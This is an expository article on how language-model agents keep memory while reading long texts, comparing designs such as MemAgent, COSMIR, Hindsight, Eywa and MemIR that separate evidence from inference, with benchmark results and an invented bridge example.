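# Agent memory that keeps evidence apart from inference

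## How language-model agents read long texts and keep notes

Agent memory is the record a language-model agent keeps of what it finds while working on a task. An agent needs one whenever its material is too long to take in at once, as with a case file, a run of annual reports or a few thousand encyclopedia articles. In the simplest designs, the record is a page of running notes. Some newer designs store statements taken from the text separately from the conclusions the agent drew from them.

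*Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that shows the difference between evidence and inference. According to one Wikipedia article, John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, was the son of the 6th Earl. According to another, the 6th Earl was the son of the 5th. A reader can conclude that the 5th Earl was the 7th Earl's paternal grandfather, although neither article contains that statement. The two statements about fathers are evidence. The statement about the grandfather is an inference, and it loses its support if either of the other two turns out to be wrong.

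### Context windows, agents and harnesses

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at a time, called its context window. Engineers measure the window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Apart from what the model learned in training, everything it uses must fit in the window, including the instructions, the question, the source text and the answer it is writing.

Windows of a million tokens now exist, but filling them is often unwise. The standard architecture relates every token to every other, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. Accuracy also tends to fall long before the window is full. *MEMAGENT* (Yu, Chen et al., 2025) tested a 14-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with a million-token window. The model answered 60% of questions correctly when the text ran to 7,000 tokens, under 9% at 448,000 tokens and none at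 896,000. Newer and much larger models still show the decline. *MemReread* (Ji, Weng et al., 2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on a different set of questions, and its accuracy dropped from 73% at 8,000 tokens to 26% at a million.

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model writes an instruction, such as a search query or a request for the next page. A program called the harness carries out the instruction and puts the result into the window. This repeats until the model gives an answer. The harness also enforces the rules. The model retains nothing from one call to the next, so an agent's memory is text that the harness saves and puts back into the window. When a source is too long for the window, the harness cuts it into chunks, typically of a few thousand tokens each.

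### Multi-hop questions and the benchmarks

Notes matter most for multi-hop questions, which require combining several facts, or "hops", from different places. Much of the evidence on agent memory comes from three collections of such questions, all drawn from Wikipedia.

The oldest of these datasets is *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi and colleagues, 2018). Crowd workers wrote its some 113,000 questions, most of which require facts from two paragraphs, and marked the sentences that support each answer. A system must find the answer in those two paragraphs mixed with eight irrelevant ones or, in a harder setting, in the opening paragraphs of all Wikipedia articles. Many of the questions have shortcuts. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) describes one that seems to require identifying Kurt Vonnegut as the author of one book before naming the satirical novel that made him famous.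 The paragraphs mention only one person famous for a satirical novel, so a system can answer without working out who wrote the first book.

Trivedi and colleagues built MuSiQue, a set of about 25,000 questions of two to four hops, to keep systems from skipping hops. They chained single questions together, then deleted the earlier answer from the later question and tested whether a trained model could still answer it. If it could, they discarded the pair. To name the currency used where Billy Giles died, for example, a system has to find that he died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling. According to *ConRAG* (2026), the validation set has 2,417 answerable questions, each with 20 paragraphs, and 1,252 of these questions have two hops.

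The example about the earls of Exeter comes from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a dataset of 192,606 questions. Ho and colleagues generated them from templates and Wikidata, a database of facts that accompanies Wikipedia. Some questions compare two people or films, and others follow a chain of relations. A system must return the answer, the supporting sentences and the chain of facts that connects the question to the answer.

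These questions come with only ten or twenty paragraphs, so researchers add irrelevant articles to make the text long. Yu and colleagues used up to 6,400 articles, or about 3.5 million tokens.

Other benchmarks start from documents that are already long. MMLongBench-Doc has 1,082 questions on 135 PDFs that average 47.5 pages, and *Sculpting the Vector Space* (2026) lists text, tables, charts, images and page layout among the possible sources of evidence. The best results on MMLongBench-Doc remain far below those on single pages, according to *SynthDocBench* (2026). Databricks's OfficeQA Pro requires a system to find figures in decades of US Treasury bulletins and calculate with them. HELMET is broader, with seven kinds of task, including question answering, summarisation and writing with citations, at lengths of up to 128,000 tokens.

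### Reading in order and searching

An agent can read every chunk of a long text once, in order, and take notes as it goes. Or it can search the text. The harness indexes the chunks, the model writes a query, and the harness returns the few chunks that match it best.

Searching takes little compute because the agent doesn't read most of the text, and for very large collections it may be the only practical choice. But the query has to resemble the passage. Suppose an agent is asked where the company that once employed the singer Sachin Warrier as a software engineer is headquartered. The passage with the answer is about Tata Consultancy Services and does not mention Warrier, so the agent has to find Warrier's biography first, get the company's name from it, and search again. An agent that reads in order will come across both passages whatever the question, but it has to read everything, and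 it may reach the passage about the company before it has any reason to think the company is relevant.

Results are mixed on whether agents do better by reading a text or by searching it. Yu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model the eight articles that best matched each HotpotQA question, and it stayed within five points of their own in-order reader on texts of up to 896,000 tokens. Ji and colleagues found a far wider gap on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where their agent averaged 58% when it read the text and 26% when search replaced all reading. The difference may come partly from HotpotQA's shortcuts, since the evidence for a question that needs only one of its hops is easy to find by searching.

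Agents that search also need notes, because every result takes up room in the context window, and after enough searches the harness has to drop the early ones.

### MemAgent and free-text memory

MemAgent, a system by Yu and colleagues, is a very plain example of free-text memory, meaning notes or a running summary that mix evidence with inference. It uses a context window of about 8,000 tokens. At each step, the harness fills the window with the question, the next chunk of up to 5,000 tokens, and the current notes of up to 1,024 tokens. The model then writes a new version of the notes, which replaces the old one. After the last chunk, the model answers using only the question and the final notes.

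Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, write the step as

*m*ₜ₊₁ = π(*Q*, *c*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

where *Q* is the question, *c*ₜ the current chunk, *m*ₜ the notes so far and π the model. The notes start out empty. The formula makes the risk plain: once the agent has moved on, chunk *c*ₜ can affect the answer only through what the model put into *m*ₜ₊₁.

MemAgent uses the same amount of computation for each chunk, so reading twice as much text takes about twice as much work. The model learns what to write down through reinforcement learning. It produces many sets of notes for the same question, and training strengthens the note-taking that ended in a correct answer. After training on texts of up to 60,000 tokens, the 14-billion-parameter MemAgent scored 80% on padded HotpotQA questions at 7,000 tokens and 71% at 3.5 million. The underlying model, reading the text directly,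 fell from 75% at 7,000 tokens to 2% at 896,000. Without this training, models that followed the same note-taking procedure got much worse as texts grew longer.

### How notes lose evidence

Shi and colleagues traced one of MemAgent's failures chunk by chunk. MemAgent had to determine whether the director of *Is There Justice?* or the director of *The Barrier of Flames* died first.

1. The first chunk contained a short biography of Stuart Paton, a British director who died on 16 December 1944. Nothing had yet connected Paton with either film, and the model left the date out of its notes.
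2. The third chunk named Paton as the director of *Is There Justice?*. It also gave the death date of one Jack Harvey, in November 1954, which the model left out in the same way.
3. The fourth chunk named Harvey as the director of *The Barrier of Flames*. The agent now knew whose dates it needed. It had read both of them, and neither was in the notes.

The correct answer was *Is There Justice?*, but MemAgent gave the other film. Shi and colleagues argue that better note-taking cannot fully fix this, because a fact's relevance may depend on text the agent has not yet read. An agent can save facts in case they matter later, and a trained MemAgent does some of this, but its notes have a fixed size and these facts fill them up.

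This caused the failure on the question about Sachin Warrier, one of three failures that Yu and colleagues publish from their own system. By the 60th chunk, the notes were filling up with the headquarters of unrelated companies, including a pizza chain and a car-parts supplier. At chunk 289, the agent read that Tata Consultancy Services has its headquarters in Mumbai. It added the company at the bottom of the list, but the length limit cut the entry off before the city.

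The overall damage from this is less certain. Yu and colleagues placed the key facts of their test questions at chosen points in the text, for instance one group at the start and the other at the end. No arrangement lowered scores by more than four points compared with random placement, so trained notes seem to work well even when the facts are far apart. As they describe it, though, the test varied the facts' positions but not their order. When Shi and colleagues placed the facts more than half the collection apart, in the reverse of the order the reasoning needs, MemAgent's accuracy fell sharply. The order of the facts appears to matter more than the distance between them.

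Shi and colleagues' remedy, ReMemR1, keeps every earlier version of the notes. At each step the model may write a query, and the harness returns the old version that shares the most words with it. This recovers facts that the model wrote down and later overwrote. It cannot recover a fact that never entered the notes, such as Paton's date of death in MemAgent's run, and this is Ji and colleagues' main objection. They add that when a fact is missing from the notes, the agent cannot determine whether it overwrote the fact, has not read it yet, or is reading a text that does not contain it. The agent therefore queries too early and fills its notes with whatever comes back.

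To test this, Ji and colleagues scattered reports through a collection of essays, each recording a "logical paradox" at a facility in "Sector-X". A notice explaining that Sector-X is in City A and that such a paradox counts as a "magic anomaly" appeared only in the second half of the text. The question was how many magic anomalies the facility in City A had registered. MemAgent did better than the bare model on these questions, and ReMemR1 did worse. Ji and colleagues had to train both agents themselves at the model size they used, so these were not quite the original systems.

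If its notes are insufficient at the end of a pass, the MemReread agent writes a narrower question, rereads the whole text with that question in view, and adds the answer to its notes. With up to three rereadings, it takes three to four times as long as MemAgent. It can recover lost evidence only if the source is still available and the model detects that something is missing.

### When notes mix reading with guessing

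The gap is harder to notice when a guess has filled it. In the case of the two films, the fourth chunk also mentioned Chris Marker, an unrelated director who died in 2012. From this and the films' release dates, the model inferred that Harvey had died before Paton. It added that conclusion to its notes, copied it into the next rewrite, and based its final answer on it.

The notes in that case kept the words "we can infer", but in the Warrier case the model came to treat a guess as known and used it as a premise. After the entry on Tata had lost its ending, the notes still held a line about "the company's" headquarters in Faridabad that didn't name the company. When the model condensed its notes, it took the line to be about Tata. Over a hundred chunks later, it read that Warrier had worked for Tata and wrote that "we know" from the previous memory where Tata has its headquarters.

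ReMemR1 has the same weakness, because its notes are also free text. Shi and colleagues describe a case where the agent was asked which other models the Holden Commodore range includes. An early chunk listed the cars in a racing series, and the agent wrote in its notes that Holden also makes the Ford Falcon and the Toyota Supra. Later it read the correct answer, sedan and station wagon, and added that to the same notes. Both statements were in the same form, and the agent answered with the Ford and the Toyota.

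Even a successful run can leave an error in the notes. ReMemR1 answered the question about the two directors correctly, but near the end it added a line to its notes that gives Harvey's years as 1883 to 1954. The source gives Harvey's birth year as 1881, and 1883 is the year Paton was born. The error didn't affect the answer, which depended only on the year of death, but nobody could have spotted it from the notes alone.

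The next reader of the notes is usually the model itself, one chunk later, when it can no longer see the original passage. A person may also read them to find out why the agent gave a wrong answer. The notes are a list of plain statements, so neither reader can tell which ones came from the text. Both Yu and colleagues and Shi and colleagues present individual cases of these failures, which show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

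The problem extends beyond agents that read documents. In *Hindsight is 20/20*, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) complain that memory systems for conversational agents "blur the line between evidence and inference", and list eight that do not separate facts from opinions. Several of these authors work for Vectorize.io, which has its own memory system to promote, and the list serves to set that system apart. Other designers have reached a similar diagnosis, including those of COSMIR, which replaces free-text notes with a structured memory.

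MemReread also takes a small step toward separating evidence from inference. Its instructions tell the model to tag a claim as confirmed when it appears in both the existing notes and the answer from a rereading. But the model wrote both texts, and the tag does not point to any passage in the source. If the model misreads a sentence the same way twice, it will tag the mistaken claim as confirmed.

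## Choosing the fields and drawing the line between evidence and inference

Designers of a structured memory first have to choose its fields and decide how the agent sorts statements into them. Most designs for reading documents have one field for evidence and one for inference. *COSMIR* (Gupta, Gowaiker and colleagues, 2025) calls these gathered facts and inferred facts. *Track, Rank, Crack* (Liu, 2026), which describes a system named SLEUTH, calls them confirmed facts and active hypotheses. *MARDoc* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has an evidence memory and a reasoning memory, and *LongHarness* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has an evidence bank and a conclusion state.

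Sorting statements into fields is harder than naming the fields, and designers often leave the sorting to the model. Gupta and colleagues use one prompt to extract facts and another to draw inferences. In the extraction prompt, they ask for relationships such as who made what and what came before what. In the inference prompt, they ask for who manufactures what and what led to what. Neither prompt includes a criterion for distinguishing facts from inferences, so a statement that a certain company built a certain satellite could end up in either field.

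Putting a guess in the evidence field does more harm than putting it in free-text notes, because it looks as if it came from the source and the agent has less reason to check it.

### A record format

An entry needs an identifier, the statement itself, links and a status. An inference entry also needs some indication of confidence. Entries for the earls of Exeter could look like this:

| Identifier | Statement | Links | Confidence | Status |
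|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | John Cecil, 7th Earl of Exeter, was the son of the 6th Earl. | Passage in the article on the 7th Earl | | Active |
| E2 | The 6th Earl of Exeter was the son of the 5th Earl. | Passage in the article on the 6th Earl | | Active |
| I1 | The 5th Earl of Exeter was the paternal grandfather of the 7th Earl. | E1, E2 | High | Active |

E1 and E2 are evidence entries, and each has a source link to the passage the agent took it from. I1 is an inference entry, and its dependency links point to the entries it is based on. If E2 turns out to be wrong, anyone who follows the links can see that I1 needs to be rechecked.

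Published formats come close to this. In SLEUTH, each fact has a number and the title of its source paragraph, and each hypothesis lists the facts that support it and the facts that contradict it. The list of contradicting facts is worth the extra space because, without it, the memory can contain contrary evidence that isn't linked to the hypothesis it contradicts.

A title is enough to identify a one-paragraph source, but a 300-page report needs a more precise link. Huang and colleagues have the harness register each passage the agent reads, and each evidence entry must cite a registered passage. The harness can check that the passage exists, but the model has to judge whether the entry represents it correctly.

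Liu grades the confidence of hypotheses as high, medium or low and does not grade facts. An agent can also be unsure of evidence, for instance because a scanned figure is hard to read. A single scale would be hard to interpret because it would mix doubt about the agent's reading of a source with doubt about its reasoning.

The status field records whether an entry is still valid. In LongHarness an entry can be active, superseded by a corrected version, or retracted. The status of the thing the entry describes should go in a separate field. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory*, by Petrov, Gusak and colleagues at the memory company xmemory (2026), gives the example of a user who tried the database Postgres, found it too slow and switched to Redis. Their system marks Redis as active and Postgres as rejected. The Postgres entry is true and current, because the user did reject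 Postgres, so an agent that treated "rejected" as "no longer valid" would discard correct evidence.

### A test, and some hard cases

As a workable test, a statement counts as evidence if a reader can confirm it from the linked passage, using nearby text only to see what the passage's words refer to. If the reader also needs another entry, a calculation or outside knowledge, the statement is an inference.

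This test checks where a statement came from, not whether it is true. *Eywa* (Joshi, 2026) makes the same distinction in a memory system for conversational agents. If a user says something false or sarcastic, the system can record where the claim came from but cannot determine whether it is right.

A quotation is the simplest case, because the harness can search the source for the exact words. A paraphrase is evidence if it adds nothing to the source. If a report gives revenue of $12 million one year and $9 million the next, "revenue fell" is a fair paraphrase. "Revenue fell by a quarter" is a calculation, and "revenue collapsed" is a judgement.

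Pronouns are harder to handle, since an entry that begins with "he" is useless once the agent no longer has the surrounding text. *Document-level Claim Extraction and Decontextualisation for Fact-Checking* (2024) describes a system that rewrites "He" as "President Obama". If the name appears near the claim, one source link covers both, and the rewritten sentence is still evidence. It becomes an inference when the name comes from elsewhere. In an example from Gupta and colleagues, an early chunk of a novel describes a fight with an unnamed "pale young gentleman", and a much later chunk identifies him as Carter. No single passage contains the statement that the fight was with Carter, and COSMIR stores it as an inferred fact.

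Relative dates have the same problem. "Last week" can't be placed on a calendar without the date of the message, and even then the date has to be calculated. Hindsight, the system by Latimer and colleagues, does the conversion when it stores a fact, and its instructions also require the day of the week. The sample date in those instructions, "Saturday, June 9, 2024", has the wrong day, since June 9 was a Sunday that year. In *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead tell the model in their system, MemIR, to keep phrases such as "last Friday" and to add a date only if the fact needs one and the source clearly supports it. It is safest to store the original phrase and the date of the message as evidence, and the calendar date as an inference from them.

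A sum of two figures is an inference unless the source prints the total. LongHarness's evidence bank holds only statements extracted from passages the agent has read, so a total the agent computes belongs in the conclusion state. The model writes the expression, and the harness calculates the result and checks the evidence entries the model cites for it. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the model can still add a monthly figure to an annual one. If the document prints a total, the agent should store it separately as evidence, so that a mismatch with the computed sum can serve as a warning.

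A memory entry that records an opinion should name the person who holds it. If a critic calls a film its director's best, the agent should store "the critic considers it the director's best film" as evidence, not "it is the director's best film." Jin and colleagues instruct the model in MemIR to do the opposite, avoiding entries about someone having said something and writing "the underlying fact" instead. That makes sense for a chat in which people talk about their own lives, but when documents disagree, it removes information the agent needs to weigh one against another.

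In Hindsight, Latimer and colleagues define an opinion as a judgement the agent has formed, but their extraction format also lets the model label a statement from the conversation as an opinion. A user's view could therefore end up among the agent's own beliefs.

### Why extraction already involves interpretation

The test still relies on someone's reading of the passage, and careful readers differ, so an evidence entry written by a model is one of several possible readings. In *Decontextualization* (2021), annotators rewrote sentences so that they made sense alone. A sentence often had several valid rewritings, and annotators sometimes disagreed about what information to add. In one case they disagreed about whether the sentence could stand alone at all, and two thought it could if it began with "In Greek mythology".

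Latimer and colleagues require every extracted fact to include what happened, when, where, who was involved and why it matters, which covers emotions and motivations. The format doesn't let the model omit the reason when the speaker gave none, so the model may make one up.

Joshi's experiments suggest how much extraction can matter. Qwen3 32B correctly answered 69% of the questions in LoCoMo, a benchmark of long conversations, using a memory it had written itself, and 80% using one written by the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. On multi-hop questions, its score rose from 57% to 84%. The figures are approximate because these runs did not use the GPT-4o judge that graded the main results, but the gap is large.

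One remedy is to store the exact words behind each entry. A program can then check by simple matching that the words are in the source. But quotations take up room and often make little sense alone. The model also chooses where a quotation starts and stops, so it can leave out a qualifier such as "according to his opponents".

Eywa instead saves each message unchanged before a model extracts anything, and links the extracted facts to it, so mistakes in extraction can be repaired. On LongMemEval-S, another benchmark of long conversations, 12 of Eywa's 59 wrong answers involved a fact that the model had never extracted but that was still in the saved text. But a saved source helps only when something rereads it, and in ordinary use the answering model reads mostly the extracted facts. An agent that works with documents can get this protection with little extra work, because the harness already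 has the files and only has to keep them and store precise source links.

Rules for borderline cases can make extraction more consistent. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) requires each claim to be understandable on its own and to keep the meaning it had in context. The model may add only clarifications clearly attributable to the sentence and its context. *Molecular Facts* (2024) requires enough added detail to identify the person or event, such as the fact that a certain Jansson is a Swedish footballer, and as little as possible beyond that. Neither rule helps detect when the model has broken it.

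Petrov and colleagues use a stricter rule, in which the designer lists in advance the facts that the system must store and the values that the model must never infer. This suits the settings of a computer system, where the designer knows which facts matter, but such a list would be much harder to write for arbitrary questions about a novel.

These remedies work best together. For a document agent, storing a lightly rewritten statement with the original sentence and a precise source link adds little overhead and makes most errors checkable. When the agent is unsure where a statement belongs, it should file it as an inference. At worst, this leads to one unnecessary check, whereas an inference filed as evidence may never be checked.

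### Where the main designs draw the line

The idea of linking conclusions to their evidence is older than the current document agents. *Generative Agents* (2023) simulated a village whose characters were run by a language model. Each character had a single list of memories. Most were observations, such as "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Two or three times a simulated day, the model drew conclusions from them, called reflections:

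1. The model read the 100 most recent memories and wrote three general questions that they could answer.
2. The program retrieved memories relevant to each question, including earlier reflections.
3. The model wrote five insights and cited the memories behind each one, in the form "because of 1, 5, 3".
4. The program stored each insight as a reflection with pointers to the memories it cited.

Since reflections could cite other reflections, the links formed a tree with observations at the ends of its branches.

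The reflections changed behaviour. In one example, a character named Klaus had to choose an acquaintance to spend an hour with. With observations alone, he chose Wolfgang, the dormitory neighbour he ran into most often. When he also had reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

But the design put observations and reflections in the same list and the same form. The published example of the prompt for step 3 includes an earlier reflection, "Klaus Mueller enjoys reading a book on gentrification", among observations of what Klaus was doing. The links made it possible to trace a conclusion, but nothing in the prompt marks that line as a reflection, so the model drawing the next conclusion could not distinguish it from an observation.

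Hindsight sorts memories into four groups, which Latimer and colleagues call networks:

- **World:** facts about the outside world, such as where Alice works.
- **Experience:** what the agent itself did, such as recommending Yosemite to Alice.
- **Observation:** summaries of a person or thing that the model writes from several facts.
- **Opinion:** the agent's judgements, each with a confidence score from 0 to 1.

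The word "observation" is a trap here. In *Generative Agents* an observation is evidence, and in Hindsight it is an inference.

Hindsight separates two kinds of inference, opinions and summaries, because its operators can set an agent's temperament. In one example, a trusting and empathetic agent concluded that remote work is a net positive, while a sceptical and detached agent concluded from the same facts that it risks undermining performance. A summary should be the same for both agents. The distinction is sensible but hard to apply. For example, the instructions for summaries list "John is detail-oriented and methodical in his approach" as a good observation and "John seems like a good person" as an opinion to avoid.

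Hindsight adjusts an opinion's confidence *c* when a new fact bears on it. The model classifies the fact, and the program applies a fixed step α:

- reinforces: *c* + α, up to 1
- weakens: *c* − α, down to 0
- contradicts: *c* − 2α, down to 0
- neutral: no change

In the published example, the score for the opinion that Python is the best language for data science starts at 0.70, rises to 0.85 and then falls to 0.55, which fits a step of 0.15. The rule doesn't adjust for facts that repeat one another, so two accounts of the same event would raise the score twice.

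The larger gap is that the published format has no place in an opinion for the identifiers of the facts that support it, although it does include a short rationale and the names of the people or things the opinion mentions. The order of reading also matters. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), Hindsight's answering component processes opinions and summaries before raw facts, so the model reads its earlier conclusions before the evidence for them.

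Eywa draws the line in a different place, between the source text and everything a model wrote. Even a fact such as "Alice prefers dark mode" is a belief in Eywa, because a model extracted it and may have got it wrong. The program can revise beliefs but never the source. Before it accepts a belief, it checks that the wording overlaps enough with the source, that exact values such as dates and amounts match, that the subject appears in the source or among known names, and that the model kept any negations and expressions of doubt.

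In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed facts, mostly for too little overlap in wording or for invented values. Two thirds of the proposed facts contained no exact value to compare, so the checks depend heavily on overlap in wording. They would probably accept either "Acme bought Zenith" or "Zenith bought Acme", because both contain the same words.

MemIR has a similar line with more types of record. Jin and colleagues designed it against what they call provenance-role collapse, in which a system merges pieces of text that have different origins or functions, or treats several mentions of one thing as separate things. Suppose someone asks how many screenplays Joanna has written. Her "first screenplay", a later "project" and a "recent work" might be three screenplays or one. MemIR stores exact passages, cues such as names and times that help with searching, and claims, which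 are the only records that count as facts. Every cue and claim *x* must satisfy

∅ ≠ sup(*x*) ⊆ *S*

where sup(*x*) is the set of passages that support *x*, and *S* is the set of all stored passages. In other words, it must cite at least one exact passage.

When a search finds a passage or a cue, MemIR uses it only through a linked claim, and discards it if there is none. This keeps MemIR from treating a stray mention as a fact, but if the model wrote no claim about a passage, MemIR cannot use that passage even though it is stored. Eywa is less restrictive because it can search the original text for some kinds of question.

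Neither Eywa nor MemIR has a separate field for conclusions drawn from several facts, so the answering model has to work them out again for each question. This prevents old inferences from building up in the memory, but it leaves nothing to inspect between the facts and the answer.

### Results on long conversations

Hindsight, Eywa and MemIR all did well on tests of conversational memory. All three used the same version of LoCoMo, which has 1,540 questions. LongMemEval-S has 500 questions, with histories of about 115,000 tokens.

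| System | Answering model | Judge | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Hindsight | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-OSS-120B | 89.6% | 91.4% |
| Eywa | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o | 90.2% | |
| Eywa | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 88.8% | 88.2% |
| MemIR | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini | about 83% | |

MemIR's figure is an average of its scores in four categories, weighted by the number of questions in each. The systems used different answering models and judges, so small differences between rows mean little.

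The scores are an even poorer guide to whether separating evidence from inference helped. GPT-OSS-20B scored only 39% on LongMemEval-S when it read the whole conversation directly, so Hindsight as a whole made a large difference. But it also combines four search methods with a second model that ranks the results, and Latimer and colleagues report no test without the four-way division. They also gave the agent a neutral temperament for these tests to keep it from forming strong opinions, so the tests hardly used the opinion network. Hindsight later led a benchmark with conversations of 10 million tokens, scoring 64% against 41% for the next system, but that result doesn't show how much the division contributed either. Joshi acknowledges that Eywa also lacks a full set of ablations, which are experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see what it contributes.

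In ablations, Jin and colleagues removed MemIR's claims, cues and other parts one at a time, and concluded that keeping their roles separate makes the system more reliable. That supports separating source text from extracted claims, which is different from separating claims from inferences. On BEAM-100K, a benchmark with 20 long dialogues, MemIR averaged 48% against 41% for the best competitor. It was weaker on multi-hop questions, scoring 70% on those in LoCoMo, while a system called NEMORI scored 75%. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the need to reason across several claims, which MemIR leaves to the answering model.

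These results only partly apply to documents. In a conversation, people change their minds, and the system must decide what to store before anyone asks a question. An agent reading a set of reports usually has the question from the start, and the text doesn't change.

### A field for open questions

Some designs, such as COSMIR and SLEUTH, add an open-questions field that lists what the agent still needs to find out. LongHarness keeps its list of gaps inside the conclusion state. In MARDoc, a separate checking agent writes down what is missing as feedback for the next search, and the memory itself has no field for it.

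A missing fact is neither evidence nor inference, and if the memory has no field for it, the model may not detect the gap. When MemAgent's notes lost the location of Tata's headquarters, an entry such as "Where is the company's headquarters?" would at least have shown that the location was missing.

The field also helps distinguish a value that someone left undecided from one that nobody mentioned, a difference that Petrov and colleagues point out. If a source contains the sentence "we never settled on a timeout", that is evidence, and the agent can stop looking. If the agent has found nothing about the timeout, the question is still open.

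Open questions can also determine what an agent searches for next. In SLEUTH, each question has a priority and a proposed search, and the agent runs the search for the highest-priority question.

Liu tested what the field adds, using MuSiQue's 405 four-hop questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent got 49.9% exactly right with facts alone, 47.7% with facts and open questions, 48.9% with facts and hypotheses, and 53.1% with all three fields. The gain over facts alone is small, about 13 questions. But on all five sets of questions in the study, all three fields together did best, and facts with open questions did worse than facts alone.

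Liu explains that a question becomes useful when its answer could decide between competing hypotheses. Huang and colleagues use the same idea to define a gap, which must identify information needed to establish, qualify or revise a conclusion. An open question should therefore have a link too, to the inference entry that its answer could change.

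## Filling the fields while reading a text from start to finish

An agent that reads a text in order has to fill its evidence field before it is clear which facts the answer will need. COSMIR is the main design that does this with separate fields for evidence and inference. Gupta and colleagues built it by revising an earlier system, Chain of Agents.

### Chain of Agents

*Chain of Agents* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that divides the reading among a line of "workers", each a fresh call to a language model. Each worker receives the question, one chunk of the text and a message from the previous worker, then writes a message for the next. After the last chunk, a further call, the "manager", answers the question from the final message alone.

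This is close to what MemAgent does, except that Zhang and colleagues prompt the model without training it. They instruct each worker to write a summary that covers the previous summary and the current chunk and includes evidence for answering the question, so the message is free-text memory.

Passing messages along a line lets later workers use what earlier ones found. Zhang and colleagues compared this with having workers read their chunks separately and report straight to the manager. On MuSiQue, with Google's text-bison model, the line scored 37 and the separate workers 29, on a scale that gives partial credit for answers that share words with the correct one. A separate worker can't look for the second fact in a chain if another worker has the first. The line's score fell to 27 when the last worker answered the question instead of the manager.

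Gupta and colleagues show how the summaries go wrong. One example, from the novel with the "pale young gentleman", is a question about where Carter and another character first met. They met at their fight. In one run, the first worker left the fight out of its summary. In another, the first worker included it but the second dropped it, because nothing so far had connected the fight with Carter.

In a third case, the question was how a character named Marianne died, and the chunk contained an obviously relevant eyewitness account of his horse refusing a fence and throwing him. The worker wrote that Marianne had died mainly of grief for his wife, and that the text gave no explicit details of his death. The grief was an inference from other parts of the chapter, but the next worker couldn't tell that it wasn't the novel's own account. These are selected cases, so they don't show how often such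 errors happen.

### How COSMIR fills its memory

COSMIR replaces the summary with a memory of four parts:

*M* = ⟨*Q*, *F*₉, *F*ᵢ, *a*⟩

Here *Q* is the open-questions field, *F*₉ the gathered facts, *F*ᵢ the inferred facts and *a* the answer, which stays empty until the end.

Before any reading starts, a call named the planner turns the user's question into sub-questions. Some split the question into smaller parts, and others, called "information nets", are deliberately broad. In the example in the planner's prompt, the user asks why a company cancelled its Project Orion after acquiring another firm, Innovate Corp. The suggested sub-questions cover the official reason, but also the project's history and Innovate Corp's business, in case the official reason is incomplete.

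A worker then processes each chunk in three steps, each of which is a separate call to the model:

1. **Extract.** The model reads the chunk along with the question and the current memory, and adds relevant facts to the gathered facts. If these exceed their size limit, COSMIR deletes the oldest until they fit.
2. **Infer.** The model reads the question and the memory, but not the chunk, and adds conclusions to the inferred facts.
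3. **Refine.** Again without the chunk, the model removes questions that the memory now answers and may add new ones.

After the last chunk, a manager answers the question from the memory.

Keeping the chunk out of the Infer step is a good decision. The model can then base its conclusions only on stored entries and what it learned in training, so it can't draw a conclusion from a passage without recording the passage. But nothing prevents the model from writing a conclusion into the gathered facts during Extract.

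The entries are sentences with no identifiers, source links or dependency links, so a reader can see that the model inferred something but not what it inferred it from. The harness supplies each chunk, so it could add at least a chunk number to each fact with almost no extra work. The Infer prompt also instructs the model to return the old inferences along with the new ones, and the model may alter an old one as it copies it.

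COSMIR makes three times as many calls as Chain of Agents, but only its Extract call has to read the chunk. Gupta and colleagues used chunks of 64,000 tokens and a memory of up to 8,000 tokens. At those sizes, a Chain of Agents worker reads about 72,000 tokens per chunk, and COSMIR's two extra calls add about 16,000, or a little over a fifth.

A simpler option is to keep the free-text notes and add only the agenda. In *QwenLong-L1.5* (2025), the model passes on its notes and a brief plan of what to look for in later sections. The prompt includes a warning that both may contain mistakes.

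### An invented example: the Harrow Bridge

The bridge, the people and the places in this example are invented. The question is: how old was the designer of the Harrow Bridge when the mill that rolled its steel closed? The text has four chunks, each with one relevant passage:

- **Chunk 1:** Ada Lorne designed the Harrow Bridge, which opened in 1931.
- **Chunk 2:** The Tarn mill closed in December 1952.
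- **Chunk 3:** Workers at Tarn rolled the steel for the Harrow Bridge.
- **Chunk 4:** Lorne was born in January 1889.

The planner might begin with five questions: who designed the bridge, when the designer was born, which mill rolled the steel, when that mill closed, and what the text contains about steel mills in general. The last question serves as an information net. The table shows the memory after each chunk. It uses identifiers and dependency links, which COSMIR lacks, to make the steps easier to follow.

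| After chunk | Evidence field | Inference field | Main open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E1: Ada Lorne designed the Harrow Bridge. E2: The bridge opened in 1931. | Empty | When was Lorne born? Which mill rolled the steel? When did that mill close? |
| 2 | E1, E2. E3: The Tarn mill closed in December 1952. | Empty | Unchanged |
| 3 | E1, E2, E3. E4: Workers at Tarn rolled the bridge's steel. | I1: The mill that rolled the bridge's steel closed in December 1952 (from E3 and E4). | When was Lorne born? |
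| 4 | E1, E2, E3, E4. E5: Lorne was born in January 1889. | I1. I2: The bridge's designer was 63 when the mill closed (from E1, E5 and I1). | None |

Lorne turned 63 in January 1952 and was still 63 that December, so the manager answers 63.

I1 relies on the small assumption that Tarn had only one mill. A phrase such as "the mill closed in 1952" would hide that assumption in a summary. Because I1 is in the inference field and linked to E3 and E4, anyone checking the answer can see that neither passage quite establishes the assumption.

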